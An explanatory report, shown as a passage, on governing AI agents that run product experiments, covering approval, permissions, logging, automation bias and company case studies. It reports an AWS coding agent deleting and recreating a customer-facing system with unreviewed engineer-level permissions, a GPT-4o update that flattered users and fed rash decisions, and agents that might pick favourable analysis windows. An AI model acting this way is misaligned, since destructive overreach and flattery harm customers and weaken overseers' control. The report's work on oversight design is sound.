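In these cases, the shop should treat the irreversible part as a separate release with its own approval. The page's flag can keep its automatic rollback, but that doesn't justify letting an agent change prices or send emails.

### A change that reached every region at once

On 12 June 2025, many Google Cloud services failed around the world because a change was released without a staged rollout. Google's incident report is reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) by Ventrata, a customer whose web checkout and payments had problems during the outage.

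The failure began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to a Google service is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to it and rolled out the code region by region. The rollout revealed no problem because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and none existed yet. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields was inserted. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed everywhere, restarted and crashed again.

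Engineers were investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The code came with a "red button", a switch to turn off the new check, but the switch took about 25 minutes to prepare and 40 minutes to take effect everywhere. Google's largest regions then had a second problem. In us-central1, in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down the status page, so Google didn't post its first public notice until about an hour after the crashes began.

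Google concluded that with a feature flag, it could have turned on the check gradually, starting with internal projects, and would have caught the fault before it affected customers. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, infers that the rollout plan relied heavily on the red button for safety, and that Google may have expected the button to work faster. A rollback starts only after the damage has begun, though a good rollback plan can make a staged rollout seem unnecessary.

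The code went through a staged rollout, but the data that triggered the fault did not. Google has since promised to spread such data in stages, with time between them to detect problems, and to put changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default. The shop could make the same mistake. If it ramps the new page for six weeks and nobody uses a discount code in that time, the ramp doesn't test discount codes. An agent that then turns on a discount for all customers has made an unstaged release, even though it changed no code. The limits on an agent should therefore cover settings, prices and data as well as the flag for the page.

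### What an approval should cover

Nothing in the Google report suggests that an AI agent was involved. An incident at Amazon in December 2025 did involve one. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that a coding tool called Kiro deleted and recreated a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage. Kiro, which also writes the code in the AWS reference design, had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and no second person had to approve its changes.

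Amazon disputes the emphasis and blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could cause an incident with any developer tool. It describes the event as very limited, affecting only a service that shows customers their cloud costs. Both accounts support the same remedy, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

For the shop, five restrictions would cover most of the risk.

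**The agent has its own account.** If it used the product manager's account, it could do everything she can, and the records wouldn't show which of them changed the flag. With a separate account, the shop can give the agent less access and withdraw that access without locking her out.

**The agent may propose a change but never approve its own proposal.** This is separation of duties, as in accounting, where the person who requests a payment doesn't authorise it. A second agent running on the same model with the same data is a weak substitute for a person, because both agents are likely to make the same mistakes. The agent also must not be able to create another account and use it to approve the change.

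**The agent can change only listed parameters, up to a stated share of users.** For the checkout test, the only listed parameter is the percentage of customers who see the new page. Kuaishou's *AgentX* also relies on a list of permitted parameters. The limit has to apply to the total share, because an agent restricted to steps of 5 percentage points can still reach 100% in 20 steps. The list excludes the guardrail margins and the permissions themselves so that the agent can't relax them.

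**An approval names the exact flag version, audience and percentage.** The head of product might approve version 7 of the flag, for customers in Germany, up to 50%. If anyone edits the page, adds Austria or asks for 60%, the approval lapses. An engineer who fixes a typo on the page during the ramp could accidentally break the payment button, and the earlier checks would not have covered the new code. An approval should also expire after a set time, as LinkedIn's automatic ramps do. However, a return to the old page must not have to wait for a new approval.

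**The system logs every action.** Each entry should contain the account, the agent's model version, the old and new settings, the data used to make the decision and the approval that permitted the action. The system should also log refused attempts, since an agent that repeatedly tries to exceed its limit is either badly instructed or faulty. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

Like the decision rule, these restrictions belong in the platform's code, not in the agent's instructions. AWS does this in part of its design. Its agent merges and deploys code through a server that works with only one repository, one branch and one application, and those limits are set in the server's code.

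### Permissions for the checkout page

Before the ramp starts, the shop's head of product could approve the decision rule, the version of the page and a ramp up to 50% of all customers.

| Share of customers | The agent may | A program must | A person must |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Start the approved ramp | Restore the old page if payments clearly fail | Be on call |
| 10% | Advance if the check at 1% passes, or hold | Restore the old page if a guardrail shows serious harm | Decide what to do if the check is unclear |
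| 50% | Start the test and read the result at the planned size | Do the same, and block any change to the page or the rule | Decide mixed results, as the rule requires |
| 100% | Prepare the release, then carry it out after sign-off | Reject it unless version, audience and share match the approval | Sign off on the release |

The agent and any engineer on the team can restore the old page at every stage. Resuming the rollout after that requires a new check. If a fault in the page caused the rollback, resuming also requires a new version and a new approval.

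The step from 10% to 50% needs particular care because it exposes more customers to the page than any other step before the release. At 10%, a one-week check would usually detect a failure rate of 1.6% but often miss one of 1.3%. That risk is tolerable for an automatic step if the monitor keeps running and the next stage has an automatic rollback. If the new page also charged customers a different price, the shop should require a person to approve the step.

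Some companies will treat approving the rule as the decision to ship. They can include a 100% rollout in the first approval, so that the agent may release the page if the result clearly meets the rule and nothing has changed. The program would still check the version, audience and rollout share against that approval.

### What two vendors offer

The testing platforms now have many of the parts for such a system. The details come from the vendors' own descriptions and are not evidence that the products prevent bad releases.

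In GrowthBook 4.4, a team can attach guardrail metrics to a ramp, and the software then automatically holds, advances or rolls back the release. One sample ramp starts with employees for 24 hours, moves to 25% and then 100% of free users, and repeats those two steps for paying users. This order protects the most valuable customers, but free users may behave differently, so success among them is weak evidence about paying users.

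According to GrowthBook's *Ship fast with a safety net*, customers can require manual approval before a chosen stage of a rollout. A change to a flag becomes a draft revision, and the platform publishes it once a reviewer approves it. Agents' requests go through the same review as people's and appear in the same log.

Changes need approval only if a customer sets up that requirement. GrowthBook includes agent connections and the audit log in all its plans, but automated ramps only in the two paid plans and approval workflows only in the more expensive of those. A company on a cheaper plan could give an agent access to its flags without a workflow that makes the agent wait for approval. Version 4.4 also lets customers require approval for the switches that turn a flag off. That prevents accidents like the one at Google in May 2025, but in an emergency the team would have to find a reviewer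 before using the switch.

A shared gate doesn't guarantee separation of duties either. Anthropic's *GrowthBook*, the page for a plugin that connects its Claude models to the platform, lists managing "draft revisions and approvals" among the agent's skills. Whether an agent can approve a draft depends on the permissions of the account it uses. Before relying on the gate, the shop should test whether the agent can approve its own draft and whether an approval stays in place after the draft is edited.

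The AWS design has a stricter ramp than GrowthBook requires, but it has no sign-off step. The agent first tests the change on 10% of traffic, split evenly between the two versions. If the new version wins, LaunchDarkly raises that version's share of traffic to 20%, 30% and 40%, with about an hour of monitoring at each stage, and then straight to 100%. A three-hour ramp can miss a fault that appears only in the evening or at the weekend, and the final step more than doubles the number of people affected.

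The design also lacks separation of duties, because the AWS agent proposes the change, has Kiro write it, reviews the code, merges it and starts the release. The review is a check, and the agent stops and asks for help after three failures. But if the agent misunderstands what the change is for, nobody else has to look at it before it reaches every customer.

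## What a human approver adds, and who answers for the outcome

A sign-off step requires one person to look at the checkout page before it reaches every customer, and she can consider things the test didn't measure. Suppose the new page sells more because it shows a countdown to the end of an offer that never ends. Payments work and the page meets the rule, but customers who see through the trick will trust the shop less, and no metric in the rule records that. She may also know that the shop has promised customers they will never need an account, though the new page requires one, or that the shop plans to replace the whole checkout in two months.

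People who know the business can also tell when an effect is implausibly large. If moving a button seems to raise purchases by 15%, an experienced manager will suspect an error in the logs, as the Wikimedia Foundation's staff did when rounding the corners of a donation box appeared to do so much damage. The checkout rule would still release the page as long as the validity checks passed.

An agent can do some of this work, such as comparing the page with the shop's published promises and the test result with past results. It will miss less as managers write down more of what they know. But it can't answer for a release. The shop, a customer or a regulator can ask the approver why she approved the page, and she may check it more carefully because she expects to be asked.

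### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

Before the launch, OpenAI scored the new model on sets of test questions, ran safety evaluations and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, in what the company calls "vibe checks". The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

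The test scores looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI had to decide whether a vague objection from a few testers should outweigh good numbers. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the update for at least three days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The 500 million figure comes from OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term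 feedback and doesn't mention the testers' doubts.

**The metrics couldn't show the harm.** OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it in the A/B test partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both, and a larger test would only have made the result look more certain. Each part of the update had also looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks the parts may have caused the problem in combination.

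Users can like a quality that the company wants to remove. Fortune (2026) reports that some users protested when OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found the newer model cold. They were only about 0.1% of users, and the version they defended was not the withdrawn update. But their loyalty suggests that a longer test based on user satisfaction might not have caught the problem either.

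Human sign-off didn't stop the release, even though the people who approved it had heard the testers' warning. According to OpenAI, those who sensed the problem could report it but had no formal power to hold the launch, and those who had that power trusted the automated evaluations and A/B tests. The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was giving those results more weight than the testers' judgment.

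OpenAI has since promised to treat bad model behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its launch evaluations. For the checkout page, the team could similarly add a row to the decision rule so that a tester's objection holds the release. They would have to specify whose objection counts and what happens next.

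The value of such a row depends on how often testers object to harmless changes, which OpenAI doesn't report. Suppose one update in 20 has a harm that the metrics miss, and testers object to half of those updates and to 10% of the harmless ones. An objection then raises the probability of harm from 5% to about 21%. That justifies a closer look, but about four objections in five would still be false alarms. These are easy to overlook in hindsight because companies rarely publish accounts of launches that testers disliked but that went well.

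### How approval becomes a formality

OpenAI's managers considered the objection, but an approver who handles requests all day may stop reading them. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

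Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. The more important measure is how many harmful commands the reviewer stops. To measure that, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

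Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue made them worse, but even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so fewer requests would solve only part of the problem.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than an engineer at work, although they knew someone was evaluating them. A ship decision is more like a plan than a single command, and the 39% suggests that people engage more with plans. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so that figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans they would catch.

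The change advisory boards at many banks and insurers, which review planned changes to the company's computer systems, show a similar pattern. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority studied changes that financial firms made in 2019. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), a law firm's summary, reports that these boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some had never rejected one. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the regulator suggested that the boards might work more like air traffic control than quality assurance. A board with that role mainly keeps changes from conflicting with each other.

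Here too, the approval rate is hard to interpret without the failure rate. Out-Law News reports that 3.8% of major changes led to an incident. With a failure rate that low, a board that approves 95% of requests could be rejecting the right ones or picking them at random. Only a board that never rejects anything is certain to block no bad changes, though it might still improve changes by asking questions or making teams prepare better.

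**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and check them less carefully. It matters for sign-off because the approver usually starts from the agent's summary and recommendation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and found two flaws. First, research on how people work with algorithms suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because everyone assumes that a person will catch the errors.

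Some of the policies ask for "meaningful" oversight, but stronger wording doesn't make people better at detecting errors. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that overseers often have many cases and little time. Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve the agency's case.

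Green writes about official decisions, in which an error can deprive a person of a benefit or their freedom. A company that runs A/B tests and can roll back its changes is in an easier position, but his demand for evidence applies equally if it tells its customers or board that a person approves every release.

### What DORA found about outside approval

In its 2019 *State of DevOps* report, DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software, compared organisations that need approval from a board or a senior manager outside the team with organisations that don't. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that outside approval was associated with slower delivery, and that there was no evidence linking it to a lower share of failed changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with a formal outside process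 were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

An earlier analysis had a similar result. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book, reports in a passage reproduced by Vinta Software that outside approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed, and that organisations using it took longer to restore service after a failure. The passage concludes that such approval is worse than no approval at all.

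One explanation is that slow approval leads to larger releases. If approval takes two weeks, teams collect more changes for each request. A larger release is more likely to contain a fault, and when it fails, engineers have more possible causes to check. DORA says its data supported this explanation.

These are correlations from surveys, so they don't justify the book's conclusion. A company may add an approval board after serious outages, and DORA says that organisations often react to problems this way. Banks may have both strict approval rules and old, fragile systems, which would make the boards look worse than they are. The finding on speed is partly true by definition, since delivery time includes the wait for approval. The surveys also found no evidence that approval reduces failures, but this is weaker than showing that it prevents none.

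The results also provide little evidence about whether a change should ship. DORA counts changes that break something, so its count would not include a checkout page that runs perfectly but shows a fake countdown. For individual changes, DORA recommends review by a colleague on the team, supported by automatic tests. It reserves senior sign-off for business decisions, such as how much risk to accept for an earlier launch. Its findings are therefore evidence against approval by people far from the work, but not against approval by someone who knows the product and has a real trade-off to judge.

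### What makes approval real

An approver needs few enough cases to give each one proper attention. If the shop sends her 40 releases a week and each one needs half an hour, sign-off takes 20 hours. In practice she will give each release five minutes and read only the agent's summary. A shop that can't spare the 20 hours should let the rule settle the routine cases and send her the four or five that need judgement.

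She also needs her own access to the data, because an agent's summary may contain a mistake that she can't detect from the summary alone. She should be able to open the dashboard, compare the group sizes and try the page on her own phone. The shop could hide the agent's recommendation until she has written down a provisional decision, so that she has an opinion to compare it with. That seems a sensible precaution against automation bias, but the shop should test whether it changes any decisions.

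The approver must be able to refuse without being penalized. If an approval takes one click and a refusal takes a two-page explanation and an awkward meeting, most people will approve. Most will also approve if their bonuses depend on the number of launches. A refusal should hold the release automatically until someone with higher authority overrules it in writing.

A company should count how often each approver refuses a release, but a low count may be due to chance. Suppose 4% of the releases an approver reviews have a fault that she could find. Even if she finds every one, there is a 29% chance that she refuses none of the first 30 releases. The chance that she refuses none of the first 100 is under 2%, so having no refusals by then is a reason to worry that she is missing faults.

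The more direct method is to copy Anthropic's experiment. Once a month, the shop could send the approver a release request with a planted fault, such as unequal group sizes or a page that breaks a published promise. The system must release nothing if she approves it, and she should know that such requests exist. If she catches 9 of 12 in a year, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. That range is wide but enough to distinguish her from the testers in Anthropic's study, who caught one in seven.

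The planted faults cover only problems the shop thought of, so they can't show how well she would notice a harm nobody expected. To judge that, the shop has to look at real releases that went wrong and ask what she could have known when she approved them.

### Answering for the outcome

Even if measurements show that the approver catches almost no errors that the rule and the monitor would have let through, a company might still want a named person to sign off on each release. If a release goes wrong, someone has to explain the failure, repair the damage and prevent a recurrence. This accountability is a separate reason for sign-off, and it can conflict with the aim of reducing errors, because everyone else benefits from having an approver to blame even if that person catches no errors.

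*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility when a highly automated system fails, even though she had little control over the system. Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone because she protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on another reading, which misled them into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error. Much less attention went to the plant's managers, who had ignored recurring trouble with the filters for weeks, and to the designers,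 who had left out the information the operators needed.

Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they mishandled a stall they could have recovered from. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft. The automation had also left the two junior pilots with little practice at flying by hand. Elish cites research showing that as automation increases, pilots pay less attention and their skills fade. A product manager who has read only agents' summaries for a year may likewise find it hard to analyse a test herself.

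Elish doesn't deny that the operators and the pilots made serious mistakes, but she objects that their share of the blame was much larger than their share of the control. In her counterexample, a 1980s radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the public blamed the machine. The technicians couldn't have seen the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known. Elish chose her cases to explain the idea, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that the operator is most at risk of excessive blame right after a public accident, before anyone has examined the design.

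The same thing could happen at the shop. Suppose the new checkout page doesn't work on an old phone that 0.05% of customers use. In a week, about 25 people can't pay. The overall rate of failed payments rises from 1.00% to 1.05%, well within the margin, so the page meets the rule. The agent reports that payments are fine, and a product manager signs off. When a customer complains publicly, the product manager is the only person named in the record.

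| Person named | What this person controls | What this person should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst who wrote the rule | Metrics, margins, checks and the action for each result | A foreseeable harm that the rule left out |
| The product manager who approved the release | Whether this release goes ahead | A warning sign that she could see, or a check that she agreed to make and skipped |
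| The head of product, who owns the checkout page | What the team builds, what the agent may do, how much time people have for review | The outcome as a whole, including the repair |

If the shop holds only the approver responsible, it punishes the person with the least influence over this failure. She could have asked for the results by phone model, but nobody had told her to, and nothing in the numbers suggested she should. Holding only the rule's author responsible is fairer here, since checking each common phone model is an obvious precaution. But it would be unfair when new facts appear after the author has finished, and it would encourage authors to write rules that send every difficult result to someone else.

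The head of product is the best person to answer for the outcome because she decides whether an agent may release pages, whether the team tests old phones, and whether the approver has half an hour or five minutes. Having to answer for failures gives her a reason to fund better checks. But she also gets the credit for successful launches, so she shouldn't approve exceptions to the rule.

The analyst and the product manager should still answer for their own parts. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody seems responsible for its failure. The shop can avoid this by recording each person's part before the release and naming one person who answers for the outcome. In a small company one person may hold all three roles, which keeps the record simple but means nobody else has checked her work.

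A company can also protect its technology by blaming the settings around it. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls for the outage involving its coding agent Kiro. That explanation fits Elish's pattern, but it may also be correct. Checking it means asking who chose the agent's permissions and who could have changed them, which leads back to the owner of the system.

### The legal duty in the EU

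The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. An agent that releases a checkout page would not normally count as high-risk. If a recruitment site tests a new version of a tool that ranks applicants, the duty applies to the tool. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its output, override it and stop it, and the Act says they should be aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't require a named person to sign off on the result of each A/B test.

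The duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the *National Law Review*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, including recruitment and credit. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028.

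## How companies with experiment-running agents divide the decision

The EU's oversight duty doesn't cover most product tests, so companies can decide for themselves who approves a release. In 2026, several companies published accounts of agents that run experiments on recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products each user sees. Most of these accounts describe the agents as autonomous, but the companies differ in which parts of the release decision they leave to people.

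Kuaishou has two such systems. AgentX proposes changes to the app's feeds, writes the code and evaluates the live tests. The other, described in *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), uses records of past experiments to adjust how the app recommends products in short videos. NetEase's AutoLR, where the KEEP ratchet was found, improves the models behind two feeds of the DASHEN app. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe agents they built at Google to improve the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page.

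### Who lets a change into a live test

Starting a live test is a small release decision because it exposes users to a change. AgentX checks each idea automatically and passes the best ones to a human reviewer, who can approve, revise, defer or reject them. *AgentX* reports a three-week trial in which three copies of the system, running in parallel, produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed the checks and the review, 100 reached a live test, and 10 qualified for full release.

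Human reviewers may have had little to do with the low pass rate. About 65% of the 268 rejected ideas needed an unavailable setting, for example because another experiment was using it. Another 15% needed data the live system didn't provide. Only about 1% failed because the hypothesis was weak, a guardrail was at risk or the test was likely to find nothing. The figures don't separate rejections by people from rejections by software, so they don't measure what human review added.

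A person also has to create the test, because the AgentX team's instructions forbid the launch agent from doing so. The agent may begin gradually rolling out the new settings only when a user authorises it. The paper's main text describes a more automatic process, in which the system extends new settings after a minimum waiting period unless monitoring detects instability. A company copying the design would have to choose between the two versions.

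People have a narrower role in Kuaishou's A/B Agent. Five agents score each proposed strategy on correctness, evidence, completeness, feasibility and novelty, and the feasible strategy with the highest overall score goes to a live test. Human experts may stop a strategy before the test starts if it threatens the system, but they don't modify strategies or judge whether the benefit is worth having.

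Jiang and colleagues checked whether such scores predict live results. Given one past strategy that improved its main metric and one that didn't, the overall score was higher for the one that did about 87% of the time. A separate language model produced these scores, so the result is only indirect evidence about the five agents that choose the strategies.

At YouTube, agents can run live tests without an engineer approving each one. One agent proposes changes to the model and scores them on stored data. Once a day, a second agent ranks all the candidates, starts live tests of the best ones, assigns traffic to them and ends tests of candidates that have dropped in the ranking. According to Wang and colleagues, engineers only have to supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end.

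In one project, the YouTube agents tuned four settings of the reward, the score that the model learns to maximise, using only live tests and no offline score. In two weeks they found a combination that engineers had failed to find in several months, but they also exposed users to every bad setting they tried.

At NetEase, engineers choose among the candidates that AutoLR has scored offline. The language models cost 3 to 4 yuan (roughly 50 US cents) per attempt, not counting the computing power for training. Because candidates are this cheap, the engineers' choice is the main limit on how many changes reach users.

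### Who reads the result and judges the benefit

In AgentX, agents read the live result and return one of three verdicts. KEEP requires a statistically significant gain in the main metric, of at least a minimum size, and no unacceptable harm to the guardrail metrics. EXTEND continues the test, and DISCARD ends it and records why the idea failed, so later proposals can avoid the same mistake.

If data are missing, the agent shortens or moves the period it analyses. This is safe if the choice depends only on which days have complete data. But if the agent has already seen the results, it could look for a week with good results, as some of Meta's experimenters did. To prevent this, a fixed program could choose the period before the agent sees any results.

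*AgentX* describes how agents tried in two rounds to increase watch time by promoting videos that viewers later share, save or replay. The first version raised watch time by 0.021%, too little to be reliable, and the number of active devices fell slightly. The evaluating agent concluded that using shares, saves and replays as a signal also promoted low-quality viral videos. The agents added a quality threshold, and the second version raised watch time by 0.071%.

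The diagnosis is plausible, and the agent was right not to treat the first result as a win. But the team gives no confidence interval for either figure, and testing each new version increases the chance of a false win. Of the 100 ideas in the three-week trial that reached a live test, about 90 probably had no effect. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of those would win by luck, so perhaps two of the ten launchable results were false. The minimum gain would remove some of these, but the team doesn't say how large it is.

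AgentX is stricter about the lessons it takes from offline research than about its KEEP decisions. It records a lesson as confirmed only after at least two independent runs support it and another agent has tried to refute the explanation. In one case, a new component raised a model's offline score slightly, but the system didn't record the gain because the training logs showed that the component was almost inactive. A one-line correction made the component work, and the gain became about seven times as large. KEEP requires neither a repeat test nor a check of the mechanism. Repeating only the ten positive live tests would have been an easy precaution.

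Kuaishou's A/B Agent judges benefit with a formula:

U = Σ wⱼΔⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −Δₖ)

The first sum adds up the changes in the core metrics, and the second adds up any losses in the guardrails. Each change Δ counts for less when its measurement is uncertain. The weights w set the importance of each metric, and λ sets the penalty for guardrail losses. Whoever chooses w and λ makes much of the judgement about benefit in advance, as the shop's head of product does when she approves the checkout rule. People may therefore still set the values behind individual judgements, even though they don't make those judgements themselves.

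Such a formula can settle a trade-off between metrics without a person. The system's best strategy raised the total value of goods sold by 4.8%, but its 1.1% rise in orders was not significant. A strategy designed by human experts raised orders by a significant 2.3%, while its 2.7% rise in sales value was not significant. A manager who wants more customers to form a buying habit might prefer the experts' strategy, but the agent will choose the system's if the formula gives enough weight to sales value.

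The YouTube agent that ranks candidates receives a list of metrics in order of importance, along with guardrail limits such as a 1% cap on one metric's increase. Wang and colleagues show these limits in the agent's written instructions. If no program also enforces them, a model that misreads the instructions could keep a harmful test running.

One change to the model's architecture improved the main metric for the watch page by 0.12%. The corresponding metric for YouTube as a whole changed by −0.02% (interval −0.05% to +0.01%). The watch page may simply have drawn activity from other parts of YouTube. Whether that is a benefit depends on what the company wants, which is a good reason for an engineer to review the metrics.

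Some changes also affect what the model is rewarded for. The YouTube agents added a signal to the reward for whether a user is actively engaging with the site, and both main metrics rose. They also replaced the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, which changed how well the model learns but not what it is rewarded for. A company could reasonably let an agent judge new optimisers by their metrics but require human sign-off for new rewards.

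AutoLR's independent work ends before the live test. People judge the live results, the offline evidence, the guardrails and the readiness of the code at a Launch Review.

### When a large gain overrides a guardrail

AgentX blocks a change if it severely harms guardrail metrics and sends it to human review if the harm is moderate. A change that causes moderate harm can still go ahead if the gain is large enough to justify it. The AgentX team designed the guardrails this way because strict limits would also reject many good changes.

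Companies also have a good business reason to allow exceptions, because under an absolute veto no number of extra buyers could make up for ten more failed payments. AgentX therefore combines several business objectives into one score based on users' long-term value, so a small loss in one metric doesn't automatically stop a change.

The weakness is the winner's curse, because exceptions go to the changes with the largest measured gains. Suppose the shop allows an exception when the gain in buyers is at least three times the rise in failed payments. A new page raises failed payments by 0.2 points, so it needs a gain of 0.6 points, but its true gain is 0.4 points. With 50,000 users per group, the test shows a gain of at least 0.6 points about 15% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain averages about 0.7 points, so the exception looks justified. With 140,000 users per group, the page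 would qualify about 4% of the time.

A single fault can also cause both a very large gain and the damage. For example, a bug that submits orders twice can raise both purchases and failed payments. Reviewers should therefore look for a common cause before weighing the gain against the damage.

A short test misses most of any later loss of loyalty, so reviewers who compare the measured gain with the measured damage will also tend to allow too many exceptions.

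If the shop's rule states how many buyers offset one user with a failed payment, the shop can combine the two counts into a single metric. It would give each buyer one point, subtract three points for each user with a failed payment, and release the page only if the interval for the difference in score between the groups lies above zero. This accounts for the uncertainty in both numbers. If AgentX's combined score already includes the main gain, reviewers who allow a change because that gain is large are counting it twice.

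In NetEase's offline evaluations, by contrast, AutoLR discards any candidate that breaks a guardrail, whatever its score. Zhang and colleagues write that this mirrors the vetoes at human Launch Reviews. Trade-offs suit harms that the company would accept for a large enough gain, such as a few failed payments, while a veto is better for harms it would not accept for any gain, such as leaked card numbers.

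AgentX's instructions are stricter than the paper's main text in one respect. When a test runs on both of Kuaishou's apps, harm to a guardrail metric on either app prevents a KEEP decision. The team doesn't report how many of the ten launchable results needed an exception or how any exceptions turned out, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy works.

### Who authorises the full release

NetEase is the clearest example. People at its Launch Review meeting decide whether a tested change goes to all users. The AutoLR system (short for "Auto Launch Review") automates only the preparation for that meeting.

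Zhang and colleagues want to eventually extend the automation to live tests and full release. They point out that the human gates limit the immediate harm from the KEEP ratchet to a less reliable search and wasted trials. If NetEase removed those gates without fixing the ratchet, the same errors could reach users.

The evidence on AgentX at Kuaishou is less complete. The team reports how many results from the three-week trial qualified for full release, but not who approved them. In a separate study, AgentX sent 22 new recommendation models to live tests. Five had positive results, but only two of those five passed launch review. The team doesn't explain why the other three were refused or say who took part in the review.

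Jiang and colleagues mention full deployment as the last stage of a strategy's life, but they don't say who, if anyone, approves it for A/B Agent's strategies. Their restriction on human experts applies to the review before a test, so it doesn't establish that the agent releases strategies to all users without approval.

The YouTube paper is similarly unclear about whether anyone must approve a launch. Wang and colleagues report several production launches and describe an engineer's review of the metrics as the final human step. That review suggests that a person decides, but it counts as sign-off only if a launch can't proceed without it.

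Zhang and colleagues briefly describe PILOT, the subject of a 2026 technical report. In their description, fixed programs make PILOT's statistical decisions, check permissions and commit lasting changes. This doesn't establish who approves a launch, because such programs could enforce a person's approval or release a change without one.

The other is Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent, which works on the models that rank advertisements. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes it as an autonomous agent for the whole life cycle of these models, and Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) adds that REA designs, runs and analyses experiments. An experiment on a model can be a training run on stored data, so an agent can do all of this without authority over a launch. It is unclear who approves the launches. Meta's ABTest Agent leaves the launch decision to people, but REA may work differently.

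### What the reported gains are worth

Employees of the companies that built these systems wrote or co-wrote the accounts and chose which results to include. A company whose agent released a harmful change would have little reason to publish it. The published gains are therefore better evidence of what such systems can achieve than of what a company adopting one should expect.

The fifth strategy from Kuaishou's A/B Agent raised sales value by 4.8%, compared with 2.7% for the human experts' final version, a difference of 2.15 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues give a confidence interval for each result but not for the difference. If these are 95% intervals and the tests were independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −1.6 to 5.9 points, so the data don't establish that the agent did better than the experts.

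The fifth strategy was also the best of five, which tends to exaggerate its gain. The agent tested all five in eight days, spending one or two days on each, while the experts took 14 days for ten rounds. A two-day test can't cover both weekdays and a full weekend, and it leaves no time for a novelty effect to fade.

Jiang and colleagues also report positive changes in all four guardrails for that strategy, but all four intervals include zero. The interval for sales through live video runs from −0.43% to 2.05%, so a small loss remains possible. Under Spotify's rule, this result would be acceptable only if the possible loss were within a margin fixed beforehand.

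For AgentX, the team compares one copy of the system with one engineer working in the traditional way.

| Per week | One copy of AgentX | One engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 |
| Results that qualify for full release | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Total gain in time spent in the app | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |
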